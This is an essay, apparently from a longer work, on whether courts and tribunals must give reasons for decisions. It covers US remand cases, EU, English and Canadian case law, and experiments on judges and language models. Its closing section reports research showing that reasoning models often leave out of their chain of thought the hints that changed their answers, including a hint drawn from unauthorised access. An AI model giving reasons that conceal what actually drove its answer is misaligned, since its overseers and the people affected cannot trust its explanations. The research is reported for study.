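A court that finds an agency's explanation inadequate normally remands the decision, or sends it back to the agency. The agency may then reach the same result for better reasons. In *Chenery*, the commission reissued its order, this time based on its own experience with company reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Remand can also change the outcome. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation responded to *State Farm* by requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in from September 1986. Manufacturers could again choose between airbags and automatic belts, so the airbags-only rule that NHTSA had failed to discuss did not become law.

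Sometimes the delay caused by review matters more than the reasons. The Commerce Department was free to try again to add the citizenship question to the census, but the government had told the Court that it had to finalise the form within days. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Voting Rights and Democracy* records that the administration then announced it would print the forms without the question.

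All the parties in *Regents* agreed that the department could lawfully end DACA if it explained itself properly. Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling's only practical effect would be some delay while the department relabelled Nielsen's reasons. Alito complained that the courts had blocked the rescission for an entire presidential term without ever holding that DACA could not be rescinded. The Trump administration left office in January 2021 with DACA still in place. Dorf on Law's *United States v. Texas, Regents, and the Roberts Legacy on DACA* (2023) recounts that President Biden acted on DACA immediately on taking office.

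Courts do not remand every flawed decision, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider whether an error did any harm. In *Wages*, the FDA told applicants that their plans for keeping products away from minors would be "critical", but then declined to read them "for the sake of efficiency". It argued that this made no difference, since it had later read very similar plans from other companies and rejected them too.

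If courts accepted that argument whenever an agency would probably have reached the same result, *Chenery* would have little force. The appeals court's rule, which required a remand unless the law left the agency no choice, would send decisions back over trivial slips. Alito rejected that rule and doubted the FDA's version. He quoted Judge Henry Friendly's view that when an agency has relied on a bad reason, a court should generally remand even if there is a strong possibility of the same result. A remand is pointless when the mistake clearly had no bearing on the decision, such as when one of many factual findings was wrong. The Court left the cases in between unresolved.

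### Drafting exercises and slow rules

If an agency can get the result it wants by writing a better memorandum, review may look like a test of drafting, and an easier one once an AI system can write the draft. *SCOTUS Explains How to End Biden's Immigration Programs*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that wants less immigration, quotes a DACA supporter's complaint that *Regents* "reads like a playbook" for rescinding the programme properly. It also quotes a later trial court's remark that the duty to consider reliance "does not set a high bar".

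A different complaint is that courts demand too much. An agency that cannot tell which omission a court will call important has an incentive to discuss everything, so a rule may take years. Administrative lawyers call this ossification. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that the threat of demanding review helped drive agencies away from making rules. Car safety was already a well-known example. Mashaw and Harfst (1990), in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, gave the courts much of the blame for NHTSA's shift from setting safety standards to recalling defective cars.

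Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and found that agencies kept issuing many rules, usually fairly quickly. This is evidence against a general paralysis of rulemaking. It is weaker evidence about the most ambitious rules, which attract the most lawsuits, and a count of published rules omits any that agencies were too cautious to propose.

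Studies of what happens after remand bear on both complaints. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that challengers who won a remand obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of cases. Remand is therefore more than a matter of redrafting. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, followed rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had sent back, and found that agencies usually managed to carry out their policies in the end. The findings are compatible, because a challenger can win a change that matters greatly to it while the agency keeps the core of its rule.

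A new explanation can also be harder to give than the drafting complaint implies. Duke could attribute the end of DACA to the law. To end forbearance as well, the department would have had to say publicly that it was choosing to expose people who had grown up in the country to deportation, and to defend that choice. Some officials will gladly sign such a statement, and review of this kind will not stop them.

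### How demanding is the standard now?

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily blocked an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state borders. The agency had designed the plan for 23 states, but lower courts had since suspended the earlier EPA decisions it relied on in about half of them. Commenters had asked whether the emission limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. Five justices thought that the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, said that the agency's method for setting the limits did not appear to depend on how many states took part, and that its reasoning was clear enough from the record.

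A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court instead sided with the agency. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah to carry crude oil, after producing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court held that the board should have examined more fully in the report the extra drilling and refining that the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Writing for the majority, Kavanaugh told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope of such reports. He also blamed intrusive review for delaying construction projects and raising their costs, much as critics blame it for the ossification of rulemaking.

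The cases differ in what the agencies had left out. The board had identified the effects of drilling and refining and explained why it did not analyse them further, so the dispute was about how much detail was enough. In the majority's view, the EPA had not answered a specific question it had received about the basis of its plan. Barrett, in dissent, found the answer in the same record, so judges can disagree even about whether an agency has answered a question.

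## How much must European and Commonwealth authorities explain?

The EU treaties state the duty to give reasons outright, whereas US courts had to read it into a statute that does not mention reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU institutions to state reasons for their legal acts. This includes legislation, so EU lawmakers must give reasons where the US Congress need not. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to good administration, which under paragraph 2(c) includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions".

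In *CJEU Joined Cases C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P / Judgment*, a set of extracts from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the top EU court explains that the duty to give reasons allows a person to judge whether a decision is worth challenging and a court to review it. The Charter separately guarantees effective review by a court, which judges cannot provide without knowing why the authority decided as it did.

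### A university's microscope

In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice stated its test for adequate reasons and explained why they matter most when an authority has wide discretion. Between 1979 and 1981, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community, the EU's predecessor, made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office let the microscope in duty-free, then demanded DM 31,110 in duty. In 1983 the European Commission ruled that a Philips microscope was equivalent, so the university had to pay.

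Because such questions are technical, the court had until then overturned the Commission's rulings only for manifest error or misuse of power. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that this protected importers enough. The European judges agreed that the Commission needed discretion in complex technical evaluations, but held that this discretion made procedural guarantees more important. The Commission had to examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. These duties let judges check whether a scientific comparison had a proper basis, even if they cannot repeat it themselves.

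The Commission had failed on every count. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments, but nothing showed that these experts knew any chemistry, biology or geology. The university had no chance to address them, although it knew best what its research required. The Commission had also copied its statement of reasons from an earlier decision.

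Under the court's test, a statement of reasons must show the authority's reasoning clearly and unequivocally enough for the people concerned to defend their rights and for the court to review the decision. The copied wording failed because the university could not tell from it whether the Commission had misjudged the two microscopes.

### Missing reasons and bad reasons

The judges did not decide whether the Philips microscope was in fact equivalent. EU law treats an inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the reasons are right. If the Commission had written that the Philips microscope could do everything the university needed, that statement would have been adequate even if it was false. To challenge it on substance, the university would have had to show that its biologists needed something the Philips model could not do.

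A win on procedure may prove temporary, like a remand in the United States. But in practice, a claimant who has only a vague statement of reasons cannot show that the reasons behind it are bad, so she has to complain about the vagueness first.

### A levy based on other banks' secrets

The most detailed EU ruling on adequate reasons concerns a bank levy calculated by formula. Banks pay annual levies in advance into the Single Resolution Fund, which helps to deal with failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, divides each year's target among the banks. An EU regulation prescribes the method, which adjusts for risk. For each risk indicator, the Board sorts the banks by their figures into groups called bins, and the results determine the multiplier it applies to each bank's levy.

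A bank's levy therefore depends on how its figures compare with its competitors' figures, which are business secrets. When the Board fixed the levies for 2017, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, knew its own figures but could not redo the calculation, and it sued.

In September 2020 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decision as it applied to Landesbank. It held that the bank had to be able to verify the amount, and that the decision and its annex did not contain enough information to do so. It attributed part of the problem to the regulation and declared the provisions containing the method unlawful. It also held that the Board had not proved that the decision was authentic, an objection the judges had raised themselves.

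The Commission and the Board appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union set that ruling aside in *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021). It held that the General Court had not given the Board a proper chance to respond on authenticity, and that the Board's document system did authenticate the decision. The General Court had also required the Board to explain too much. An authority that demands money need not always disclose everything needed to check the amount, and EU law generally forbids it to share one company's secrets with another.

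However, confidentiality could not deprive the duty of its essence. The Board had to give Landesbank the method of calculation and enough information to understand, in broad terms, how it had treated the bank's situation relative to other banks'. The judges explained that the Board could disclose the upper and lower limits of each bin without revealing any bank's figures. If a bank scores 5 on an indicator and learns that its bin runs from 4 to 6, it can confirm that it is in the right one. The remaining steps used combined data, which the Board could publish anonymously. Since the regulation allowed these disclosures, it was lawful.

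Landesbank still won, because the Board had withheld information it was free to disclose. Neither the annex nor the Board's website had given the limits of the bins or the values of the indicators. The Court annulled the decision for that bank but kept it in effect for up to six months while the Board prepared a new one.

This regulation is much more like a code than a statute that relies on the word "unfair", but the bank still needed reasons, because it could not check the result without knowing something about the inputs. The Court conceded that Landesbank would not be able to detect every error in the other banks' data. But the bank could confirm that the Board had used the bank's own figures, spot implausible ones from its knowledge of the industry, and decide whether to sue. Judges could then demand the confidential data and examine them without passing them on. This protects a bank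 that has noticed something odd better than one whose levy is wrong but looks plausible, since the latter has no particular reason to go to court.

Kerlin and Ceran, two members of the Board's legal service, argue in an article that the judgment matters wherever EU authorities rely on confidential information, and that it leaves open how much explanation is adequate in such cases. Seven banks, including Landesbank, later had their 2021 levies overturned because the Board had not properly explained that year's target, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Board's decision concerning 2021 contributions*.

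### When English law requires reasons

English common law imposes no general duty on public authorities to give reasons. Parliament and ministers have required reasons for many kinds of decision, and courts also require them where fairness calls for it.

The leading case on fairness is *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), about prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. After the trial judge made a recommendation, the Home Secretary fixed the minimum period each prisoner had to serve before the Parole Board could consider release. The House of Lords held that a prisoner was entitled to know the judge's recommendation and the Home Secretary's reasons. Lord Mustill pointed out that prisoners who knew only the facts of the crime and the length of the period had "virtually no means of ascertaining" whether the decision had gone wrong, so they could make little use of the right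 to seek judicial review.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath applied the same principle to decisions that affect a wider public. A council committee had approved 521 homes in a protected Kent valley, although its planning officers had recommended limiting the number to 365. When councillors follow their officers' advice, the public can usually find the reasons in the officers' report, but this committee had rejected part of the advice and given no formal statement of its own reasons. Environmental regulations already required such a statement, but Lord Carnwath said the common law would have required one too, given the public controversy and the departure from both policy and advice.

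Lord Carnwath accepted that this left some uncertainty about when the duty arises. In an earlier case, Lord Justice Sales had worried that such duties would slow planning and deter public-spirited people from serving on councils. Lord Carnwath replied that councillors must have rational grounds anyway, so stating them is no great burden. The claimant in the invented overpayment case is closer to the prisoners in *Doody* than to the objectors in *Dover*, because an official has decided something about her alone and without reasons she would see only the result.

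### A brief list that was good enough

When an English authority must give reasons, courts usually judge whether they are adequate by the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on her own land without planning permission. The land was in the Green Belt, the protected countryside around a city, where national policy allowed such development only in "very special circumstances" that clearly outweighed the harm. A planning inspector decided that her status as a Gypsy, her chronic ill health and the lack of any other site for her together amounted to such circumstances, and granted permission for as long as she needed the home.

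The Court of Appeal quashed the permission. It thought that a mere "catalogue of hardship" could not justify overriding the policy, and called for a much fuller analysis. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Brown's summary of the law is still the usual starting point:

- the reasons must be intelligible and adequate, but they can be brief;
- they must enable the reader to understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues";
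- they need not deal with every relevant consideration;
- a challenge succeeds only if inadequate reasons have substantially prejudiced the challenger.

Lord Brown accepted that others might have refused permission, but wrote that "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector". A short explanation was enough because the only real issue was a value judgment about whether Mrs Porter's hardship was serious enough, and by then nobody disputed the facts. The inspector had also explained why he differed from a colleague who had refused her permission in 1998. Council sites still had some room then, and her health had since become much worse. Schauer's argument requires such an explanation from anyone who departs from an earlier decision.

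In another case, from Doncaster, an inspector had allowed a Gypsy family to stay in the Green Belt mainly because moving would disrupt two children's schooling. The judge found the result so perplexing that he doubted whether the inspector had applied the right test. Reasons that would be adequate for a predictable conclusion may therefore be inadequate for an unusual one.

The English approach seems to conflict with the European one in the microscope case. The European judges insisted on reasons because the Commission had wide discretion. In an earlier planning case that Lord Brown relied on, Lord Bridge thought that when a decision is essentially a matter of discretion, a challenger must show that a gap in the reasons raises a substantial doubt about the decision's lawfulness. The difference is partly due to the kind of judgment involved. The Commission could have said much more by comparing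 what the two microscopes did, whereas the inspector could not have proved, even with much longer reasons, that one woman's health outweighed a stretch of countryside.

### Canada: what the person argued and what was at stake

The Supreme Court of Canada recognised a common-law duty to give reasons in *Baker v Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had worked in Canada for years without legal status and had four children there. She asked, on humanitarian grounds, to apply for permanent residence from within Canada. An immigration officer refused her request without explanation. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent a more junior officer's notes, which focused on her mental illness, her number of children and the likely cost to the welfare system.

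The Court held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, particularly when a decision is very important to the person concerned. It accepted the notes as reasons, then overturned the decision because they gave a reasonable observer grounds to suspect bias and showed that the officer had not taken the children's interests seriously. Baker could not have proved either point from the refusal alone.

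Twenty years later, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) made reasons central to judicial review. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false Canadian identities. He learned who they were only at 16, when US authorities arrested them in 2010. People born in Canada are normally citizens, except the children of a diplomat or "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". In 2014, the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate in a brief letter, on the ground that his parents had been such employees.

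The Court held that the Registrar could not reasonably apply the exception to the children of people without diplomatic privileges and immunities. Vavilov had raised many of the arguments for limiting the exception in this way before she decided, and she had not answered them. Judges normally send such a case back to the decision-maker, but they can refuse when only one outcome is possible, as the Court did here.

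Canadian courts usually ask whether a decision was reasonable, and the majority in *Vavilov* held that this covers the reasoning as well as the outcome. According to passages in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must actually justify the outcome to the people it affects, and it is not enough that someone could justify it. The majority rejected Canadian judges' earlier practice of filling gaps in an authority's reasoning, which resembles the practice *Chenery* forbids in the United States. Canadian review separates missing reasons from bad ones less sharply than EU law does, because a court can find a decision unreasonable for either defect.

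Reasons must respond to the main arguments that the person made. The legal scholar Paul Daly, in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, describes this as a duty to show people that the authority has listened to them. In *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, published on Administrative Law Matters, he advises tribunals that they need not deal with arguments nobody put to them. This is fair to a busy tribunal, but it favours people with lawyers, because a claimant without one may not know that reliance on official advice matters and may never mention the telephone call in which she received it.

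Reasons must also reflect how seriously a decision affects the person. An official who takes away somebody's home, livelihood or citizenship must show that they considered those consequences and explain why the law justifies them. Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that the Supreme Court of Canada repeated this point in *Pepa*, a 2025 immigration case, and also required decision-makers to explain why they relied on particular precedents.

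In England, by contrast, Lord Bridge emphatically denied that the standard of reasons in planning cases rises with the importance of the decision. The practical difference is probably small, because someone facing serious hardship from a decision will normally raise it, and an English authority must then address it as one of the main issues. The Canadian rule helps most when someone did not spell out a consequence that the official could plainly see.

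The majority in *Vavilov* warned judges not to search reasons line by line for mistakes. Two of the nine judges agreed with the result but thought the majority had given courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. There is little sign so far that their fear has come true. Daly, in *Refreshing the Places Other Frameworks Cannot Reach*, thinks courts probably uphold about the same proportion of decisions as before, although the new approach has had a strong effect in some areas. Daly (2026) adds that hardly anyone criticised the new approach at a 2025 conference, and that none of the critics were judges or practising lawyers. Its popularity with lawyers does not show whether claimants now receive better letters.

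### Three ways to refuse the claimant

Suppose the claimant in the overpayment case asked the office to waive the £6,000 because its staff had told her the amount was right and because repaying it would leave her short of rent, but the office refused. EU law would not govern a purely domestic benefit, but its test can still help assess the refusal.

An official in a hurry might use a stock formula: "We have carefully considered all the circumstances of your case and are satisfied that recovery would not be unfair." This fails every test. Like the university with its copied paragraph, the claimant cannot tell whether the official has misjudged anything. She also has no evidence that the official considered her case carefully, even if the official did so. The letter lacks the conclusions that *Porter* requires on the two issues she raised. The majority in *Vavilov* warned against reasons that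 repeat the words of a statute and then state a result.

A more diligent official might list the factors: "We took into account our mistake, your telephone call, your spending on rent and food, your wage, your savings of £2,000 and the leaflet we sent you. On balance, recovery would not be unfair." Whether these reasons are adequate is harder to assess, because the House of Lords upheld something like a list in *Porter*. But everything on that inspector's list supported his conclusion, so the reader could see what had persuaded him. In this letter, some factors favour recovery and others count against it. The claimant cannot tell whether her savings or the leaflet outweighed the telephone call, or whether either would have been enough alone.

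In England, the result might depend on whether the parties disagree about the facts. If the office has no record of the call and doubts that it happened, the official had to say whether they believed her, and the letter is probably inadequate. If everyone accepts her account, a judge might treat the rest as a value judgment that needs little explanation. The list is more likely to fail the European test, since it names the factors in the decision without giving the reasoning. A Canadian court would probably reject it too, because mentioning an argument doesn't show that the official answered it.

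The third letter answers her directly: "You say that our staff told you the amount was right. We accept that. But our leaflet showed how a pension reduces this benefit, and you could have worked out from it that we had not counted yours. You also say that you could not pay your rent. We have looked at your wage and savings, and we will collect £40 a month, which your budget shows you can afford." This would probably satisfy the procedural requirements in all three systems, because the official has accepted her account of the call, explained why it was not decisive and responded to her concern about the rent.

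It is also the easiest letter to attack. The office sent the leaflet only four months before the payments stopped, when it had been overpaying her for fourteen months. If the overpayments were equal, she had received about £4,670 of the £6,000 by then. The leaflet may be a reason to recover the last £1,330 or so, but it cannot show that she should have noticed the mistake earlier. In EU law this is a bad reason rather than a missing one, and a Canadian court could call it a break in the chain of reasoning. The claimant could have made the same point against either of the other letters, but the office could have replied that it relied mainly on her savings.

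## Do written reasons report what decided the case?

The claimant can attack the third letter because the official relied on the leaflet there, but this will help her only if the leaflet influenced the refusal. Suppose the official took a dislike to her at an interview, decided then that she should pay, and later searched the file for a respectable ground. Her point about the leaflet's date would change nothing, because the official never much cared about the leaflet.

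A reader of the letter cannot see any of this. The US Supreme Court could call the Commerce Secretary's reason for the census question contrived only because the challengers had evidence that litigants seldom get. Researchers can instead give many deciders the same file with one fact varied at random, and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, that fact influenced some of the decisions, and the researchers can then check whether the written reasons mention it.

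### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran an experiment with US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs focused on one legal issue that was easy to understand. Each judge saw one of four versions of the file, in which a weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and legally irrelevant characteristics made the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

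A discussion paper by Spamann and Klöhn describes a study of 32 judges in which the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the defendant did. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, which is roughly seven judges out of the about sixteen who were given each defendant. Chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a hundred times. Law professors who took part in a survey had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

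Across the group, the defendant's characteristics had a large effect on the outcome, but none of the judges mentioned them in their written reasons. The judges wrote about the precedent, which had no measurable effect, and about other legal and policy considerations.

The experiment does not show that any particular judge hid anything. Many would have ruled the same way for either defendant, and it cannot identify those who would not. The result about precedent also calls for caution, because the precedent was weak by design and about eight judges per version of the file are too few to detect a small effect.

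A much larger experiment reduces that second doubt. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. This time the precedent disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. The researchers again reported no effect of precedent, and no difference between common-law and civil-law countries. The judges' written reasons did differ by country, so countries can differ in how judges write opinions without a matching difference in how much precedent affects the result.

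Other evidence is more favourable to judges. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, a study by Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and others, tested whether people's cultural values affect how they interpret statutes. According to Temple Law School's summary, the general public's answers varied with their values, but those of judges and 217 lawyers did not. The researchers concluded that legal training and experience protect against this kind of bias, though only in decisions that involve legal reasoning.

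Both sets of findings can be true. A judge may have learned to set aside political loyalties when reading a statute and still find one defendant's case more persuasive than another's. The protection that Kahan and his colleagues found also has little bearing on the invented overpayment case, where the official is not a judge and the statute requires a decision about what would be unfair.

### Students, GPT-4o and the formalist judge

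*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools in the same kind of experiment. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the law and not with sympathy for the defendant, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. The students also looked at the documents in a different pattern and wrote different reasons.

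Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Rewording the instructions did not make it decide more like the judges. Posner and Saran called it a formalist, meaning that it applies the legal rule and disregards other considerations.

Posner and Saran concluded that the human judges were better than the model, in a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes. They count it as a strength that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They add that the model performed nearly the same as students, so anyone who thinks it outperformed the judges must also think that students judge better than professionals.

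The argument from students is weaker than it looks, because experience could explain a difference between judges and students in two ways. It may teach judges when to bend a rule, or it may make them confident enough to indulge a preference. Students also aren't always the stricter group. In the study by Kahan and his colleagues, 284 law students showed only modestly less cultural bias than the general public, while the judges showed none, according to Temple Law School.

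A judge who departs from a rule for a good reason can say so, as the Ninth Circuit did in Quinlivan's case, but the judges in the war crimes experiment said nothing about the defendant in their opinions. If some of them were showing justified mercy, neither a reader nor a court of appeal could tell it from prejudice.

The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4o gave a full account of its decisions. The precedent did affect its results, so an opinion that cited the precedent would have been accurate on that point. But an experiment detects only the influences that the researchers vary, and this one varied two. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner named the unreliability of a model's explanations as one of the main obstacles to replacing judges. An AI system gives plausible legal arguments, he said,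 but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations".

### What counts as an error under a flexible standard?

The war crimes judges had a single issue of law and a weak precedent, which left them wide discretion. A stricter test of whether law affects judges' decisions would give some judges a clear rule. For *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) wrote a realistic lawsuit about a car accident and asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The accident happened in one of those states, and both parties lived in the other.

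Half of the judges were asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which follows the old rule that a court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were asked to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under this flexible standard, the court decides how much weight to give connections such as where the injury occurred and where the parties live. The researchers treated the law of the parties' shared home state as the right answer in South Dakota. They also varied which state was the accident site and which was the parties' home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

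About 77 per cent of judges chose the legally correct state under the rule, but fewer than half did under the standard. With only two states to choose from, random guessing would have been right half the time. Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had at best weak evidence that the law mattered, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard.

This time sympathy had no detectable effect, so the war crimes result does not show that judges always favour the party they like. In their own summary for a legal blog, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) mention some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. They were more surprised that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to decide as the old rule would have required.

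In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran reran this experiment with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Deciders | Case | Did the law affect outcomes? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 federal judges | War crimes appeal | No detectable effect | Yes |
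| 91 law students | War crimes appeal | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Yes | No |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence of it |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Car accident | Yes, without exception | No |

"Legally correct" is a fair description under Wyoming's rule, where a judge who picks the wrong state has made a mistake. It is much more debatable under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran adopted Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law, but conceded that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives.

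Three South Dakota judges might all apply the law of the state where the accident happened, but for different reasons. The first has forgotten that South Dakota abandoned the old rule. The second knows the current standard, weighs the connections, and thinks the place of the accident matters most in a dispute about dangerous driving. The third wants to avoid a cap on damages in the other state's law. All three choices count as errors in the experiment. The first judge has plainly made one, but the second may not have, and the third has reached a defensible result from a motive that the opinion will probably not mention.

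The outcome is the same in all three cases, so a reader could tell them apart only by the reasons. If a judge states the old rule in the opinion, the error is visible and an appeal court can point it out. But a judge who was avoiding the cap can write the same opinion as one who weighed the connections. Results from the whole group of judges help a little in working out what decided the cases. If most judges had really weighed the connections afresh, we would not particularly expect them to reach the old rule's answer, so habit probably explains a good part of the pattern.

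The models' perfect score can also be read in two ways. If the standard has a right answer in a simple case like this one, the models found it and most of the judges did not. If the standard allows more than one answer, a decider that always gives the same one has in effect adopted a rule and is applying it under the standard's name. Either way, we can learn little from the score about a word like "unfair", because nobody has a set of correct answers for it. A researcher would have to decide the invented overpayment case before grading officials on it.

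Consistency within one model does not imply agreement between models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave advice 158,388 times on whether to break a contract when a better opportunity came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Advising a client is not the same as judging, but with a gap this large, an authority that used one of these models for such a question would settle most of the outcomes by its choice of supplier. It would not give that choice as the reason in its letters to claimants.

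Researchers can also study judgment without an answer key by comparing models with ordinary people. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) did this for reasonableness, a standard courts use in much of negligence law. Some of the models followed human patterns quite closely, giving social cues more weight than economic efficiency, although textbooks teach the opposite. This result counts against the idea that language models are formalists by nature, though agreement with the public does not make a verdict right.

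### Does having to write reasons change the decision?

The evidence so far concerns whether reasons describe a decision, but writing them might also affect it. An official who intends to refuse a request might find the argument for refusal too weak and decide otherwise. The reasons would then explain the outcome because they helped produce it.

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this on Chinese judges by changing only the order of their work. Some wrote down formal reasons before giving a verdict, while others gave the verdict first and the reasons afterwards. In the case they were given, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit a passer-by, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. The judges had to decide whether to reduce the sum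 because of his poverty and the emergency.

The judges who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to follow the law. Liu attributes this to slower, more deliberate thinking, which weakens the first emotional response. He found similar effects when he presented the legal arguments in more formal language, and when he asked judges for a difficult legal definition unrelated to the case. In a fourth experiment, he told some judges that law students would read and discuss their anonymous decisions. That made no difference, perhaps because anonymous judges had little to fear from the discussion. The four experiments involved 184 judges in total.

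The claim that giving reasons disciplines the decider depends on whether the reasons are written before or after the decision. Both groups in the motorcycle case had to write reasons, so both would satisfy a duty to state them, but only the judges who wrote before deciding showed the stronger inclination towards the law. An official who decides first and then writes the letter, or has somebody else write it, may meet every requirement in *Porter* and still lose this benefit.

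A decision that follows the law more closely is not always better, either. In the motorcycle case, the rule conflicted with sympathy, and a judge might reasonably think the rule was too harsh. In the overpayment case, the rule requires the official to consider fairness. Writing reasons might make the official think harder about the telephone call. It might equally lead them to rely on whatever is easiest to defend on paper, such as a savings balance, and give less weight to real hardship that is hard to measure.

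In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on this problem. They distinguish hard cases, where the legal rule conflicts with fairness in the particular case, from easy ones, where it does not. The experiments tested whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule in a hard case. They also tested whether a precedent that departed from the rule in a hard case influences a later easy case, whether a precedent that followed the rule in an easy case influences a later hard one, and how having to give reasons changes this influence.

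The influence of hard cases on easy ones is an experimental version of Schauer's worry about general reasons. If a court excuses the motorcyclist because he is poor, its reason also covers a poor man who was merely careless. Later litigants would have less to quote if the court excused the motorcyclist without explanation. A duty to give reasons could therefore discourage mercy in the first case, or spread it further than the first court intended.

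Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short written cases and covered about 50,000 decisions. The human participants tried to balance the rule against the justice of the case. The models, when told to follow the law, largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the rules.

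Requiring reasons and supplying precedents each had little effect on the models' decisions, a result Katz and Zamir contrast with that for the human participants. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants made them somewhat less rigid, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

The models labelled "formalist" ignored justice under one instruction but ignored the law under another, so their formalism depended heavily on the instruction. A benefits office that told a model to "apply the overpayment rules" and one that told it to "do what is fair" might get opposite answers about the same claimant. Each answer would come with reasons about her case, but the strongest influence on it would be a sentence in the office's instructions, which she has probably never seen.

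The finding also removes one argument for requiring such models to give reasons. If the requirement does not change their decisions, it does not discipline them as it may discipline an official. The reasons could still help the claimant find a mistake, but only if they have some connection to the result. The models in this study were current in 2025, and later ones may respond differently.

### What a model's reasoning leaves out

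A language model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. The reasons a model writes can therefore influence its verdict only if they come first. Many recent models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Liu's more law-abiding judges worked in a similar order. This order raises the hope that reading the chain of thought could show why the model answered as it did.

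*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested that hope with a method close to the one in the judicial experiments. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it had acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought.

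Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. In one kind of improper hint, the prompt claimed that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. Claude acknowledged using that information 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Length was not a sign of honesty, since Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out.

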